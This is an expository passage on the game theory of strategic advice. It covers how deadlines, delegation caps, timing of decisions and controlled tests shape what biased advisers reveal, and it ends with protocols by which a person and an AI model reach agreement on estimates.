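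Suppose half the projects are good and the signal is right 80% of the time. The reviewer gives equal weight to the agency's payoff and to getting projects funded, whatever their quality, and both sides value each period 10% less than the one before. The agency then dismisses the reviewer with a probability of about 7% after a bad project, and an honest reviewer lasts for 135 projects on average. The agency gets about 94% of what it would get if it could see the signals itself. More patience would not raise this figure, because honest reviewers also make mistakes and the agency has to punish some of them. Fonseca proves that no rule achieves the full 100% when signals are imperfect and the bias is strong enough that the reviewer would lie without the threat of dismissal.

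Renegotiation can also move honest talk closer to the deadline when there is only one decision and the adviser learns the state gradually. Frug and Gavan (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon*, give an example with a bias of 1/8. The engineer learns only whether the state is above or below 0.4 from a first gauge reading, and learns the exact state from a later one. If the engineer reports the first reading honestly and all talk then stops, the official's loss is 0.0233.

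But after hearing "above 0.4", both parties would want to talk again once the second reading is in, and the engineer could then credibly say whether the state is above or below 0.45. An engineer whose first reading is "below 0.4" can foresee this, so they would claim "above 0.4" and later add "but below 0.45", which leads to the action 0.425 instead of 0.2. This engineer wants 0.325 on average, so the lie brings the action closer to what they want. The first report then loses its value, and the only plan that survives renegotiation is to say nothing until the second reading. By then the engineer knows too much to be fully candid, and the official's loss is 0.0365. If the buses had to leave between the two readings, the engineer could report the first one honestly, and both parties would expect to do better.

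## Deadlines set to make people reveal what they know

In Frug and Gavan's example, the official would do better if the buses had to leave before the engineer's second reading, and an official who controls the timetable could arrange that. Setting a deadline can also change what people reveal when several of them hold information, but a deadline of the wrong length can be worse than none.

### Two parties who can each give way

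Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, study two parties who must agree on one of two proposals while delay costs them both. Suppose two towns in the valley will share a flood barrier, and each has surveyed a site on its own land. A good site is worth 2 to each town and a poor one is worth 0. A town gains an extra 1 if the barrier stands on its own land, and each day of delay costs each town 0.1. At most one site is good. Each town knows only the quality of its own site, and a town with a poor site thinks there is a 60% chance that the other site is poor too. If they can't agree by the deadline, a coin toss decides. (The figures for the towns are new calculations from the paper's formulas.)

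If the towns had to decide at once, a town with a poor site would lose 0.5 on average by holding out against a good site, because the coin toss would give it 1.5 on average instead of 2. It would also lose 0.5 on average by conceding to another poor site. It should therefore concede only if it thinks the other site is more likely to be good than poor. When a town with a poor site sees a 60% chance that the other site is also poor, both towns hold out, the coin decides, and each town gets 1.07 on average, compared with 1.64 if they could share what they know. Damiano and colleagues note that no mediator could improve on the coin toss here unless the towns could pay each other or lose something by waiting.

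With a deadline of 4.7 days, the talks go through several stages.

1. **Gradual concession.** A town with a good site never gives way. A town with a poor site pays 0.1 to hold out for another day, and gains 1 if the other site is also poor and the other town concedes. These balance if a town with a poor site concedes at a rate of about 17% a day. As the days pass without a concession, each such town becomes more convinced that the other site is good, and the rate rises to 20%.
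2. **Stalling.** After 2.2 days, the chance that the other site is poor has fallen to 50%, and both towns stop conceding. They now expect any town with a poor site to give way at the deadline. If both sites are poor, both towns will concede at once and a coin will decide, which is worth 0.5 more to each than having conceded earlier. A 50% chance of gaining 0.5 just covers the cost of waiting 2.5 days.
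3. **The last-moment switch.** At the deadline, any town with a poor site concedes, so the barrier goes to the good site if there is one.

If the deadline comes within about 2.2 days, the towns are still too suspicious of each other to concede when time runs out. They stop conceding and never start again, which Damiano and colleagues call *deadlock*. With a deadline between 2.2 and 4.7 days, a town with a poor site may concede at the last moment, and longer deadlines make this more likely.

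| Deadline | What a town with a poor site does | Average payoff per town |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | holds out, and a coin decides | 1.07 |
| 1 day | holds out until the coin toss | 0.97 |
| 2 days | may concede early, then deadlock | 1.07 |
| 4 days | may concede early, then stalls, then concedes with probability 0.71 | 1.26 |
| 4.7 days | may concede early, then stalls, then concedes for certain | 1.33 |
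| 7 days | has longer to concede, stalls for 1.6 days, then concedes for certain | 1.32 |
| None | concedes at a rising rate until someone gives way | 1.32 |

A deadline of a day or less only postpones the coin toss. Beyond a day, extra time makes a town with a poor site more likely to concede to a town with a good one, until the deadline is long enough that every such town concedes at the end. After that, the good site wins anyway, and extra days only postpone the decision. That delay does these two towns very little harm, whereas too short a deadline can lose them the whole gain.

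The best deadline, when it is worth having one, is

(β/κ) × [γ\*/2 + ln((1 − γ\*)/(1 − γ₀))].

Here β is the extra value of a town's own site, κ is the daily cost of delay, γ₀ is the initial belief that the other site is also poor, and γ\* is the belief at which a town would concede immediately. For the towns, the formula gives 10 × [0.25 + ln(0.5/0.4)], or 4.7 days. The result rises with the degree of conflict, from 2.5 days when γ₀ is just above 0.5 to about 9.4 days when it is just below 0.75. Above 0.75, a good site is so unlikely that the towns do better to toss the coin at once. Below 0.5, they need no delay because a town with a poor site concedes immediately. Divorce law in Virginia follows a similar pattern. Damiano and colleagues report that it required couples in dispute over a child to separate for a year, and other couples for six months.

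The towns would have to agree on the deadline before surveying their sites. A town that already knows its site is poor would object, because it expects 0.90 from an immediate toss and 0.80 from the best deadline. A town with a good site expects 1.50 from the toss and 2.65 from the deadline. Both towns would also have to stick to the deadline. Once the stalling starts, they would both like to skip straight to the final moment, and if they expect to skip ahead, they have less reason to concede beforehand. The two-round conversation in the valley has a similar weakness, because the official is tempted to ring back.

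A random deadline doesn't help here if the risk is the same at every moment. Suppose there is about a 10% chance each day that a minister loses patience and tosses the coin. The average payoff is then 1.22, less than with no deadline. Damiano and colleagues prove that when conflict is too high for an immediate concession, the best constant risk is either zero or so high that the toss comes at once. With a constant risk, there is no final moment at which a stubborn town changes its mind, and the talks sometimes end with a toss that picks the wrong site. The engineer's phone line was different because the risk fell between two particular messages. Damiano and colleagues think that a risk concentrated at certain moments might also help in their model, but they did not study it.

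### Colleagues who want the same outcome

People can hold back information even when they agree about what to do with it. In *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) consider two partners on a joint project who each work in private and may find something useful. Either can reveal a finding and end the project at any time. In an earlier version, *Time to Decide* (2011), they describe the partners as members of a group who gather information before a decision.

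Suppose two engineers are looking for weak points in a levee. The first finding is worth 10 to each of them, and a second adds 4. An engineer working at full effort makes a finding every two hours on average. That effort reduces the engineer's own payoff by 2.5 an hour, and each hour of delay reduces both engineers' payoffs by 0.25. Full effort is worthwhile for the first finding, which brings each engineer an expected 5 an hour, but not for the second, which brings only 2.

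An engineer who has found something therefore knows that the other will stop work on hearing of it. If the other is working at full effort, silence brings an expected gain of 2 an hour and a loss of only 0.25, so the successful engineer says nothing and waits for the deadline. The unsuccessful engineer keeps working but increasingly suspects that the colleague has already succeeded. After 3.6 hours, there is only a one-in-six chance that the colleague has found nothing, and further effort is barely worthwhile.

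With a distant deadline, each engineer would rather leave the work to the other. In the symmetric equilibrium, both work at a tenth of full effort. A colleague working this slowly adds only 0.2 an hour, less than the loss from delay, so an engineer who finds something reveals it immediately. With a deadline 24 hours away, the engineers behave this way for the first 10.7 hours. If neither has found anything by then, both stay silent for the remaining 13.3 hours. In that time, an engineer who finds nothing does only as much work as 3.6 hours at full effort.

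| Deadline | Expected time taken | Expected value of findings | Each engineer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| 13.3 hours | 13.3 hours | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| 24 hours | 11.1 hours | 10.9 | 5.0 |
| None | 10 hours | 10.0 | 5.0 |

These figures are again new calculations from the model. If a manager cuts the deadline from 24 hours to 13.3, the engineers take *longer* on average, because neither ever reports early any more, but they also find more. A further cut to 3.6 hours saves almost ten hours without losing any findings, but a cut below that loses some. Campbell and colleagues show that tightening a loose deadline lengthens the expected time only if a second finding is valuable enough relative to the first, which in this example means worth more than a third as much.

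Requiring the engineers to share every finding immediately would lower the best achievable payoff in this example from 7.4 to 5.0. An engineer who can keep a finding secret has more to gain from making one, which partly offsets the temptation to leave the work to someone else. If findings were public, the engineers would work at full effort only for the final 1.2 hours. Campbell and colleagues prove that secrecy gives the higher payoff whenever the deadline is the best one for the team. Openness can still be better if the deadline is very short and a second finding isn't worth the effort it takes.

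A larger team doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When more people are working, each is more likely to think someone else has already succeeded, so full effort doesn't last as long.

### Two informed advisers and no last moment

Suppose two engineers have read the gauges and know the exact state, and each has a bias of 0.256. If they report simultaneously and the official must act at once, the official can't always get the truth by comparing their reports. Say one engineer reports 0 and the other 0.5. If the truth is 0, the second engineer has exaggerated and would gain from any action between 0 and 0.512. If the truth is 0.5, the first has understated the flood and would gain from any action above 0.5. Whatever the official does might reward a lie. In the valley's model, full honesty is possible in a single exchange only if the sizes of the two biases add up to less than 1/2.

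In *Wait and See*, Eső and Fong (2008) also let the official wait and ask again. In their equilibrium, both engineers report the true state every time they speak, and the official acts as soon as they agree. If one engineer lies, the reports differ and the official waits. Since the other engineer keeps telling the truth, they can agree only on the true report. A lie can therefore only delay the decision, which hurts the liar too, so both engineers tell the truth the first time and the official acts without delay.

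After a disagreement, the official waits without having promised to, because the official expects to learn the truth in the next round and finds that worth the delay. If each minute of delay lowers the official's payoff by 0.002, perfect information is worth a wait of up to 42 minutes, so the official will willingly wait ten minutes for another call. The result holds for biases of any size and direction, provided that both advisers know the state, everyone dislikes delay, and the next round comes soon enough.

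It also needs a conversation with no known last round. If the buses must leave at six, the final call is an ordinary single exchange, and Eső and Fong point out that the advisers may prefer to say nothing until then. A random deadline avoids this problem if the conversation is likely enough to continue after each round. So a hard deadline can stop two informed advisers from being honest, although it helped the towns reach agreement.

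Other equilibria exist, including babbling, and two engineers with the same bias might agree to exaggerate. Eső and Fong suggest choosing advisers with opposite biases. If the state also lies on a single scale, no other equilibrium is better for both advisers than the one in which they tell the truth immediately.

If the engineers' readings contain errors, honest reports will sometimes differ. The official can't punish every disagreement with a delay, because once both engineers have said all they know, there is nothing left to wait for. In Eső and Fong's solution, the advisers hold something back. In their example, each adviser has an estimate between 10 and 99, and the two estimates nearly always match and never differ by 5 or more. The advisers first announce only the last digit of their estimates. An adviser with an estimate of 34 who hears "5" knows that the other's is 35, but the decision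 maker can't tell whether the estimates are 34 and 35 or 84 and 85. The advisers then give their full estimates, at once if the last digits match and after a delay if they differ. The decision maker waits because the missing digit is so valuable.

An adviser who misreports the last digit will almost certainly cause a mismatch and a delay, so both report honestly. As errors become rarer, the expected delay shrinks to zero. But the decision maker must be willing to wait longer for the truth than either adviser would wait for their own preferred action. If delay harms all three equally, this condition holds in the valley for biases up to about 0.289, which just includes two engineers with a bias of 0.256.

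Small departures from common knowledge disrupt communication more in some other models. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) reports that when the conflict between the decision maker and the advisers is moderate, an arbitrarily small probability of "disagreement states" makes communication break down completely.

### Pressure on an adviser who is still learning

With a single adviser, pressure can help if the adviser needs time to find out the truth. In *Strategic Gradual Learning and Information Transmission*, Frug (2015) gives the example of a patient who is equally likely to be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill. The best amount for the patient to spend on treatment is 0, 1 or 2 respectively. The doctor agrees about healthy patients but wants ill patients to spend 1 more than their best amount. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount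 they prefer.

A doctor who already knew the diagnosis could credibly say only whether the patient was ill, because the doctor would always claim that a mild illness was severe. The patient would then spend 1.5 on any illness. Frug's doctor starts out knowing nothing and has two tests, one for each illness. Each test takes one period, and the patient can't see which one the doctor does first. The doctor has plenty of time to do both before the patient must decide.

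Even so, the patient can learn the truth by believing a diagnosis of severe illness only if it comes after the first period. The doctor then has to choose which test to do first:

- If the doctor tests for the severe illness first and reports honestly, the patient spends 1 less than the doctor wants whenever the patient is ill. The doctor's expected loss is 2/3.
- If the doctor tests for the mild illness first, a positive result lets the doctor claim that it is severe and get exactly the spending they want. But after a negative result, the patient is either healthy or severely ill, and the doctor doesn't know which. Claiming severe illness might lead a healthy patient to spend 2, while waiting means that a severely ill patient will spend only 1. The expected loss is 4/3.

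The doctor therefore tests for the severe illness first. If the result is negative, the doctor could still claim it was positive, but the patient might be healthy, so the doctor prefers to do the second test and report the result honestly. Both do better than they would if the doctor were fully informed, with the patient's expected loss falling from 1/6 to zero and the doctor's from 5/6 to 2/3.

Frug calls this *strategic pressure*, because nothing outside the conversation forces the doctor to hurry. The patient's beliefs create a separate deadline for each diagnosis, and the deadline for the most tempting diagnosis comes first. With more than two illnesses, the doctor must test for them in order of severity, starting with the worst. The method fails if the doctor can do both tests in one period. It also fails if the mild illness is more than three times as likely as the severe one, because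 the doctor would then rather look for the mild illness first and exaggerate.

### News held back until the last minute

A fixed deadline also helps people who want to avoid scrutiny. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) models someone who wants to look good on a known date, such as an election day, and chooses when to release information for the public to examine. Releasing it early suggests confidence but gives the public more time to check it. In equilibrium, people with something to hide release it later than people without. The timing of US presidential scandals and stock-market flotations supports this prediction.

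Suppose checkers have a 20% chance each week of exposing a false claim. A false claim made ten weeks before an election has an 11% chance of lasting until the vote unexposed, compared with 80% for one made a week before. Voters know this and are suspicious of late news, but they can't dismiss it entirely, because honest people sometimes learn important things late. An official who faces the same problem could stop accepting new claims some time before the decision, so that there is some time to check even the last ones.

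## Ask again, act now or hand over the decision

An official who is short of time can also let the engineer decide. This takes no conversation beyond the instruction and uses everything the engineer knows, but the engineer will clear more of the valley than the official wants. The figures for the valley are new calculations from the model, except where a paper is named.

### What delegation costs the official

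An engineer who may order any evacuation will order θ + b. This differs from the official's ideal by b in every state, so the official's loss is b².

The official can do better by setting a maximum. Suppose the engineer may clear any share of the valley up to a cap c. In states below c − b, the engineer orders what they want and the official loses b². In higher states, the engineer orders c and the official loses (c − θ)². Adding these up over all states gives

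loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

As the cap rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². It therefore falls until c = 1 − b and rises after that. With the cap at 1 − b, the loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

The cap limits the engineer when the state is between 1 − 2b and 1. Those states average 1 − b, so the cap is also what the official would choose knowing only that the engineer wanted to exceed it.

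| | b = 1/12 | b = 0.256 |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.0278 | 0.0833 |
| Best known two-round talk | 0.0255 | 0.0711 |
| Best mediator | 0.0255 | 0.0635 |
| Full delegation | 0.0069 | 0.0655 |
| Delegation capped at 1 − b | 0.0062 | 0.0432 |

The loss with the best mediator exceeds the loss with capped delegation by b(1 − 2b)²/3, which is positive for every bias b below 1/2. No conversation can do better than the best mediator, so capped delegation beats conversation of any length, even if talking takes no time. Capped delegation also helps the engineer, whose expected loss at a bias of 0.256 is 0.045, against 0.137 in the best two-round conversation.

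Delegation without a cap is less reliable. It beats the mediator only when the bias b is below 1/4, where b² is less than b(1 − b)/3. At a bias of 0.256 it still does better than two rounds of talk, but at 0.3 its loss is 0.0900, and the official would do better to act without any advice.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, first compared delegation with a single message and concluded that a decision maker should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the uncertainty. In the valley, a message with two intervals leaves a loss of b² + 1/48, and finer codes also leave more than the b² lost under full delegation. Full delegation therefore does better whenever a single message can convey anything. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

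### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

Under *arbitration*, the engineer reports to a neutral party whose ruling binds the official. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best arbitrator just applies the cap, even though an arbitrator could use any rule, including one with the random draws that make a mediator useful. Melumad and Shibano had already shown this for rules without randomness.

To see why, suppose the arbitrator tries to help the official by lowering the action by a small amount δ in every state below some level t, where the cap doesn't bind. This reduces the official's loss by about 2bδt. But engineers in those states now get less than they want, so they would overstate the flood unless the arbitrator made the larger actions riskier. The action's variance must grow with the reported state until it reaches 2δt, and stay at least that high for all higher reports. This adds at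 least (2 − t)δt to the official's loss, which is more than the reduction because 2b is at most 1 and t is below 1.

### Keeping to the bargain

The official has to leave the engineer's order unchanged. Below the cap, each order reveals the state, so the official would like to cut it by b. If the engineer expects that, the order becomes just another message. Delegation therefore works best when the engineer gives orders directly to the drivers and the official can't override them.

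The official also has to refuse to discuss exceptions to the cap. *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) shows what happens otherwise, in a model where the adviser can prove what the state is. An engineer who finds the cap too low can show the official the gauge readings, and the two then settle on the action θ + ab, where a is the engineer's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. The official loses (ab)² from this joint decision, and at least that much whenever the engineer prefers to decide alone. The official therefore keeps lowering the cap so that more cases are negotiated, until the engineer can no longer decide anything alone.

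The official does better with joint decisions than with capped delegation only if a² is at most 1 − 4b/3, where a is the engineer's bargaining weight and b is the bias. At a bias of 0.256, the weight can be at most about 0.81. If it is higher, the official would do better to be unreachable. Arve and Honryo find that decision makers delegate less when they are more likely to be available for talks. With two similar advisers, the decision maker does best to be always available to one and never to the other.

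Setting the cap requires an estimate of the bias, but a poor estimate does limited damage. If the official thinks the bias is 0.1 when it is 0.256, the cap is too high and the loss is 0.048 instead of 0.043. If the official thinks the bias is 0.256 when it is 1/12, the loss is 0.010 instead of 0.006, still far below the loss of 0.0255 under the best conversation.

### An engineer who hasn't read the gauges yet

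The comparison also assumes that the engineer already knows the state. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2011) found in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* that delegation can be the worse choice if learning the state takes effort.

In their model, the engineer takes readings, each of which comes out "high" with probability θ. With n readings and honest reports, the official's loss is 1/(6(n + 2)). Suppose the bias is 1/12 and each reading adds 0.008 to the engineer's loss. An engineer with full authority takes three readings, because a fourth would reduce the loss from uncertainty by only 0.0056. The official's loss is then 1/30 from the remaining uncertainty plus 1/144 from the bias, or 0.040.

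If the official keeps the decision and can see how many readings the engineer takes, the official can threaten to ignore the engineer unless they take four. The engineer prefers to comply because being ignored would leave a much larger error. The engineer can also report honestly, because with so few readings the smallest possible exaggeration is 1/6, which is no better than the truth for someone who wants an extra 1/12. The official's loss falls to 1/36, or 0.028. The decision is more precise than if the official took the readings at the same cost per reading, because the official would also stop at three.

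The threat is hard to believe, because an official given three honest readings would rather use them than ignore them. Argenziano and colleagues show that talk can still be the better choice without the threat, but under narrower conditions.

An engineer may also choose *what* to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* models an expert who can study either party's ideal action. An expert with authority over the decision learns only which action suits the expert. If the expert can only advise, the decision maker discounts advice based on such information, which in some cases leads the expert to study what is equally useful to both.

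### When the official knows something too

The official may have knowledge of their own. If a variance of v remains after they use it, acting alone leaves a loss of v, while full delegation leaves a loss of b². So the official should keep the decision when their typical error, √v, is smaller than the bias b.

If the official can tell from the rain whether the state is above or below 1/2, acting alone leaves a loss of 1/48, or 0.021. With a bias of 0.256, that is less than half the loss of capped delegation. The remaining range is half as long as the full scale, so this bias is equivalent to 0.512 on the full scale. Neither talk nor any form of delegation helps when the equivalent bias is above 1/2, so the official should act alone.

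With a bias of 1/12, the official should still delegate but can use the rain to set better caps of 5/12 in the lower half and 11/12 in the upper half. This reduces the loss from 0.0062 to 0.0054.

Ying Chen (2009) shows in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information* that, under mild conditions, a decision maker can't credibly share what they know before asking for advice. An official who can't delegate may therefore be unable to convince the engineer about the rain before asking for advice.

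Suppose the official has a crude gauge that reads "high" with probability θ and "low" otherwise, and the bias is again 1/12. If the engineer believes the gauge read "high", one message can divide the scale into three intervals, with cuts at 0.116 and 0.459. If the engineer believes it read "low", one message can divide the scale into only two, with a cut at 0.196. An official who expects a large flood responds more strongly to an alarming message, which makes exaggeration less attractive and lets the engineer convey more information.

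An official whose gauge reads "low" would therefore claim that it read "high", because the lie leaves a loss of 0.010 and the truth leaves 0.024. The engineer knows this and ignores the claim. However, Ying Chen found restrictive conditions in which a decision maker can gain by revealing part of what they know. She also found that when the decision maker keeps quiet, the adviser's message sometimes distinguishes extreme states from moderate ones, much as in the two-round conversation at a high bias.

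### Choosing when to act

So far the official has chosen the size of the evacuation. If the official must instead decide *when* to act, the conversation can continue as time passes, and an adviser who wants delay becomes much more useful. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies an adviser who can say "now" or "not yet" at every moment while the decision maker is free to act or wait.

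Their simplest example can be set in the valley. The official has to open a spillway, and the best time is equally likely to be any moment between one and two o'clock. Only the engineer knows that time. Each of them loses the square of the number of hours between the opening and the time they prefer.

First suppose the engineer wants to open the spillway 7.5 minutes later than the official does, a bias of 1/8. With only one message, sent before one o'clock, the engineer can do no better than report whether the ideal time is before or after 1:45, and the loss is 0.0365. No conversation completed before one o'clock could achieve a lower loss, even with a mediator.

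If the engineer can speak at any time, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The engineer says "not yet" until 7.5 minutes after the official's ideal time, then says "now".
2. The official realises on hearing "now" that the ideal moment has passed. Waiting longer would only make things worse, so the official opens the spillway immediately.
3. If the engineer still hasn't said "now" by 1:52:30, the official opens it anyway. The ideal time must then lie between 1:45 and 2:00, and 1:52:30 is the middle of that range.

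The engineer has no reason to lie, because an honest engineer gets either the time they want or the latest time the official will allow. The official's loss is 0.0130, the same as under delegation with the best cap, but here the official has made no promise. The official doesn't need one, because after learning the state from a late "now", they can't go back 7.5 minutes. If they learned it from an evacuation order, they could cut the order back.

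Now suppose the engineer wants to open the spillway 7.5 minutes early. If the engineer says "now" at the time they prefer, the official works out that the ideal time is 7.5 minutes away and waits. The engineer foresees this and speaks sooner, so the official waits longer. Honest timing therefore fails, just as exact reports do. Grenadier and colleagues show that, in equilibria without random draws, continual talk with such an adviser is no better than one message at the start, so the loss stays at 0.0365.

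| | Engineer wants to act late | Engineer wants to act early |
|---|---|---|
| One message before one o'clock | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Talk at any time | 0.0130 | 0.0365 |
| Full delegation from the start | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Best delegation limited by the clock | 0.0130 | 0.0130 |

Delegation therefore doesn't help the official when the engineer wants delay, and giving up all control makes the official slightly worse off. If the engineer is in a hurry, delegation more than halves the loss. The official does even better by keeping control until 1:07:30 and then handing it over, so that the engineer can't act too early.

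Grenadier and colleagues' main model concerns decisions such as when to drill an oil well. Everyone can see the oil price, but only the regional manager knows how much oil the well holds. If the manager's bias towards delay equals a quarter of the drilling cost, the manager recommends drilling when the price is 25% above the level at which headquarters would choose to drill. Headquarters then agrees because the price has passed its preferred level. The manager therefore chooses the time in practice, although headquarters keeps the formal right to decide.

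This arrangement can still work under some random deadlines. In the oil example, part of the discount rate represents a constant risk that the opportunity disappears. A hard deadline is more damaging. If the official had to open the spillway by half past one, the same exchange would leave a loss of 0.048, of which 0.042 would remain even if the official knew the ideal time.

The official may also discover the ideal time independently while waiting. Grenadier and colleagues show that this possibility makes an adviser who wants delay speak up sooner, because staying silent benefits the adviser less when the official could learn the ideal time at any moment and act on it.

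### Advisers who control the tests

An adviser may also delay a decision by controlling which information becomes available. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, consider an adviser who starts out ignorant, chooses which tests to run, and can't hide the results. One application is a drug company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to postpone a recall.

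Suppose the FDA will recall a drug if it is more likely than not to be harmful, and currently puts the chance of harm at 60%. This is the FDA's last opportunity to decide, and the company never wants a recall. The company can run a weak test that detects one in three harmful drugs and never gives a false alarm. With probability 0.2, the test finds harm and the FDA recalls the drug. Otherwise the chance of harm falls to 50%, and the FDA is willing to leave the drug on sale. Running the test therefore cuts the chance of a recall from 100% to 20%.

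The FDA gains nothing from this test, because if the test finds harm, the FDA does what it would have done anyway, and if the test finds no harm, the FDA is indifferent between the two choices. If the FDA expects only such tests in future, it has no reason to wait for them. The company therefore has to release a small amount of information each time a recall becomes likely, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting".

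If the company would want to withdraw a clearly harmful drug, it can credibly promise a fully informative test later, and the FDA gains by waiting for it. A company whose interests are further from the FDA's would like to make the same promise, but the FDA wouldn't believe it. Orlov and colleagues suggest this is one reason to hand trials to an outside research firm. They predict that outsourced trials will be more informative on average but will happen later.

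Here too, the result changes when the adviser wants quick action, because they are tempted to release information whenever it might change the decision. The decision maker expects this and waits, so the adviser releases the information sooner. In equilibrium the adviser reveals everything at once, and may be worse off than an adviser with nothing to reveal.

In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024) find that, in their framework, an adviser who can commit to a test only for the next instant does as well as one who can commit forever. The adviser releases information gradually, and since nobody can take it back, each release limits what the adviser will want to do later. But their framework doesn't cover the model of Orlov and colleagues, where outside news keeps changing the value of acting.

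### Whether to ask once more

When the official can't delegate, they have to decide whether one more reply is worth waiting for. Suppose the reply will lead to one of two actions, which are a distance D apart, and the chance of the first is p. With squared losses, the expected fall in loss is

G = p(1 − p)D².

Let d be the cost of the delay, q the chance that the official misses the deadline by waiting, and M the extra loss from missing it, compared with acting now. Another round is worthwhile if

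(1 − q)G > d + qM.

A reply that can't change the action has a D of zero and isn't worth waiting for, however uncertain the official feels. The same is true when the engineer has no reason to answer honestly.

In the two-round conversation with a bias of 1/12, for example, the second call leads to the action 7/24 or 17/24. The chance of the lower answer is 0.3 and the actions are 5/12 apart, so G is 0.3 × 0.7 × (5/12)², or about 0.0365.

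Before that call, the official hears that the roads are filling up. Waiting for the call will add 0.005 to the loss through delay, and there is a 10% chance that the order will come too late to move anyone. Acting now would clear 7/12 of the valley. Clearing nobody instead would add (7/12)², or 0.340, to the expected loss. The two sides of the rule are

0.9 × 0.0365 = 0.033 and 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.340 = 0.039,

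so the official should send the buses now. If the chance of missing the deadline were 5%, the figures would be 0.035 and 0.022, and the official should wait for the call. The balance tips at about 8%.

Nearly all of the expected loss from asking comes from the small chance of having no order in place. The official can remove that chance by immediately ordering the evacuation of 7/12 of the valley, to take effect at the deadline unless a new order arrives. M is then zero, and the second call is worth making even with a 10% chance of failing, since 0.033 is well above 0.005. If the call fails, the engineer gets the same action as if the lottery had ended the talk, so the parties can adjust the lottery's odds to account for a known risk of failure, as they did for the storm.

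## How many rounds honest partners need

An engineer with no bias could report the exact state in one message, and the official would believe it. Honest partners need a longer conversation only when each knows something the other doesn't and neither can pass it all on at once. For example, the engineer may have years of gauge readings, and the official may have taken a hundred phone calls from residents. They can save time by exchanging only their current estimates and revising them after each message.

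### Why honest estimates meet

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. He assumed that they start from the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything, and update it correctly. If their estimates are also *common knowledge*, so that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then the estimates must be equal.

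The proof uses an average over all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. The engineer's estimate is p in every one of them, whatever the engineer observed, so the average is also p. If the official's estimate is q, the same reasoning shows that this average is q, so p equals q.

Estimates rarely start out as common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two honest people with a shared prior can make their estimates common knowledge by announcing them in turn. If each can make only finitely many different observations, they agree after a finite number of steps. Each infers from the other's estimate what the other must have seen, rather than haggling towards a compromise.

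Suppose a levee has nine sections, and exactly one is weak. Each section is equally likely to be the weak one. Sections 1, 5 and 9 each protect a care home, and the partners want to know the probability that a care home will flood. The engineer's instruments show which third of the levee contains the weak section (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9). The official's phone calls show whether the weak section is one of 1–4, one of 5–8, or section 9. Each partner knows what kind of information the other has. The weak section is section 2.

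| Message | Speaker | Estimate | What the listener can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer | 1/3 | nothing, since every third has one care home |
| 2 | Official | 1/4 | section 9, where the official would have said 1 |
| 3 | Engineer | 1/3 | 7 and 8, where the engineer would now have said 0 |
| 4 | Official | 1/4 | 5 and 6, where the official would now have said 1/2 |
| 5 | Engineer | 1/3 | 4, where the engineer would now have said 0 |
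| 6 | Official | 1/3 | nothing more, and they agree |

The partners repeat themselves until the last message, but each repetition gives the listener new information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that this can go on for any chosen number of steps before the partners agree.

Partners can also learn from each other when their estimates already match. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Two people each see one of two flips, without knowing whether they saw the same one. If both saw heads, both think there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. When the first person says so, the second raises their estimate to 94%.

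### A limit that ignores how much they know

Perhaps honest people disagree because reaching agreement would take absurdly long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with that conjecture and proved the opposite. Two ideal reasoners who announce their estimates in turn will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. The amount that either of them knows doesn't appear in the formula.

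One way to prove this is to track the average squared error of the estimates. When the official hears the engineer's estimate and revises, the new estimate draws on both people's information. Its average squared error is lower than the engineer's by exactly the average squared gap between the two estimates. If the gap exceeds ε with probability δ or more, each message removes more than δε² of error. This can happen only a limited number of times, because the error can't start above 1 or end below 0.

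Aaronson also shows that the partners don't need to send exact numbers. They can instead say "high", "medium" or "low" relative to what an outsider would estimate after hearing the whole conversation, although Aaronson's bound is then about 3,000 times larger.

Some cases come close to the original limit. In one example, each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size, so the partners need almost 1/ε² messages. The conversation is this long because the partners announce estimates. They could agree after one message each if they sent their facts directly, with more random noise on each successive fact.

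### Protocols for a person and a model

Real people and AI models don't share a perfect prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a condition on each side's track record. For each case, such as a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, the model states a probability, the person replies with their own, and they take turns until their probabilities are within ε of each other. Both then learn the true outcome and move on to the next case.

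Each side must satisfy *conversation calibration*. For example, among all the cases in which the doctor said 60% and the model then answered 40%, the diagnosis should have been correct in 40%. This must hold for every round and every pair of successive statements, but not for every possible history of the conversation. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method that makes any predictive model meet the condition by correcting its numbers as outcomes arrive. It is a demanding condition for the doctor, who has to meet it without such help.

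In a second version, the two sides name only the action they would take, such as a treatment. They stop when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best one, with benefit measured from 0 to 1. The table gives the maximum number of rounds under each guarantee, once the partners have handled enough cases.

| Agreement wanted | Two ideal reasoners | Person and model, estimates | Person and model, actions |
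|---|---|---|---|
| within 0.25 in 75% of cases | 64 | 128 | about 16 |
| within 0.10 in 90% of cases | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 100 |
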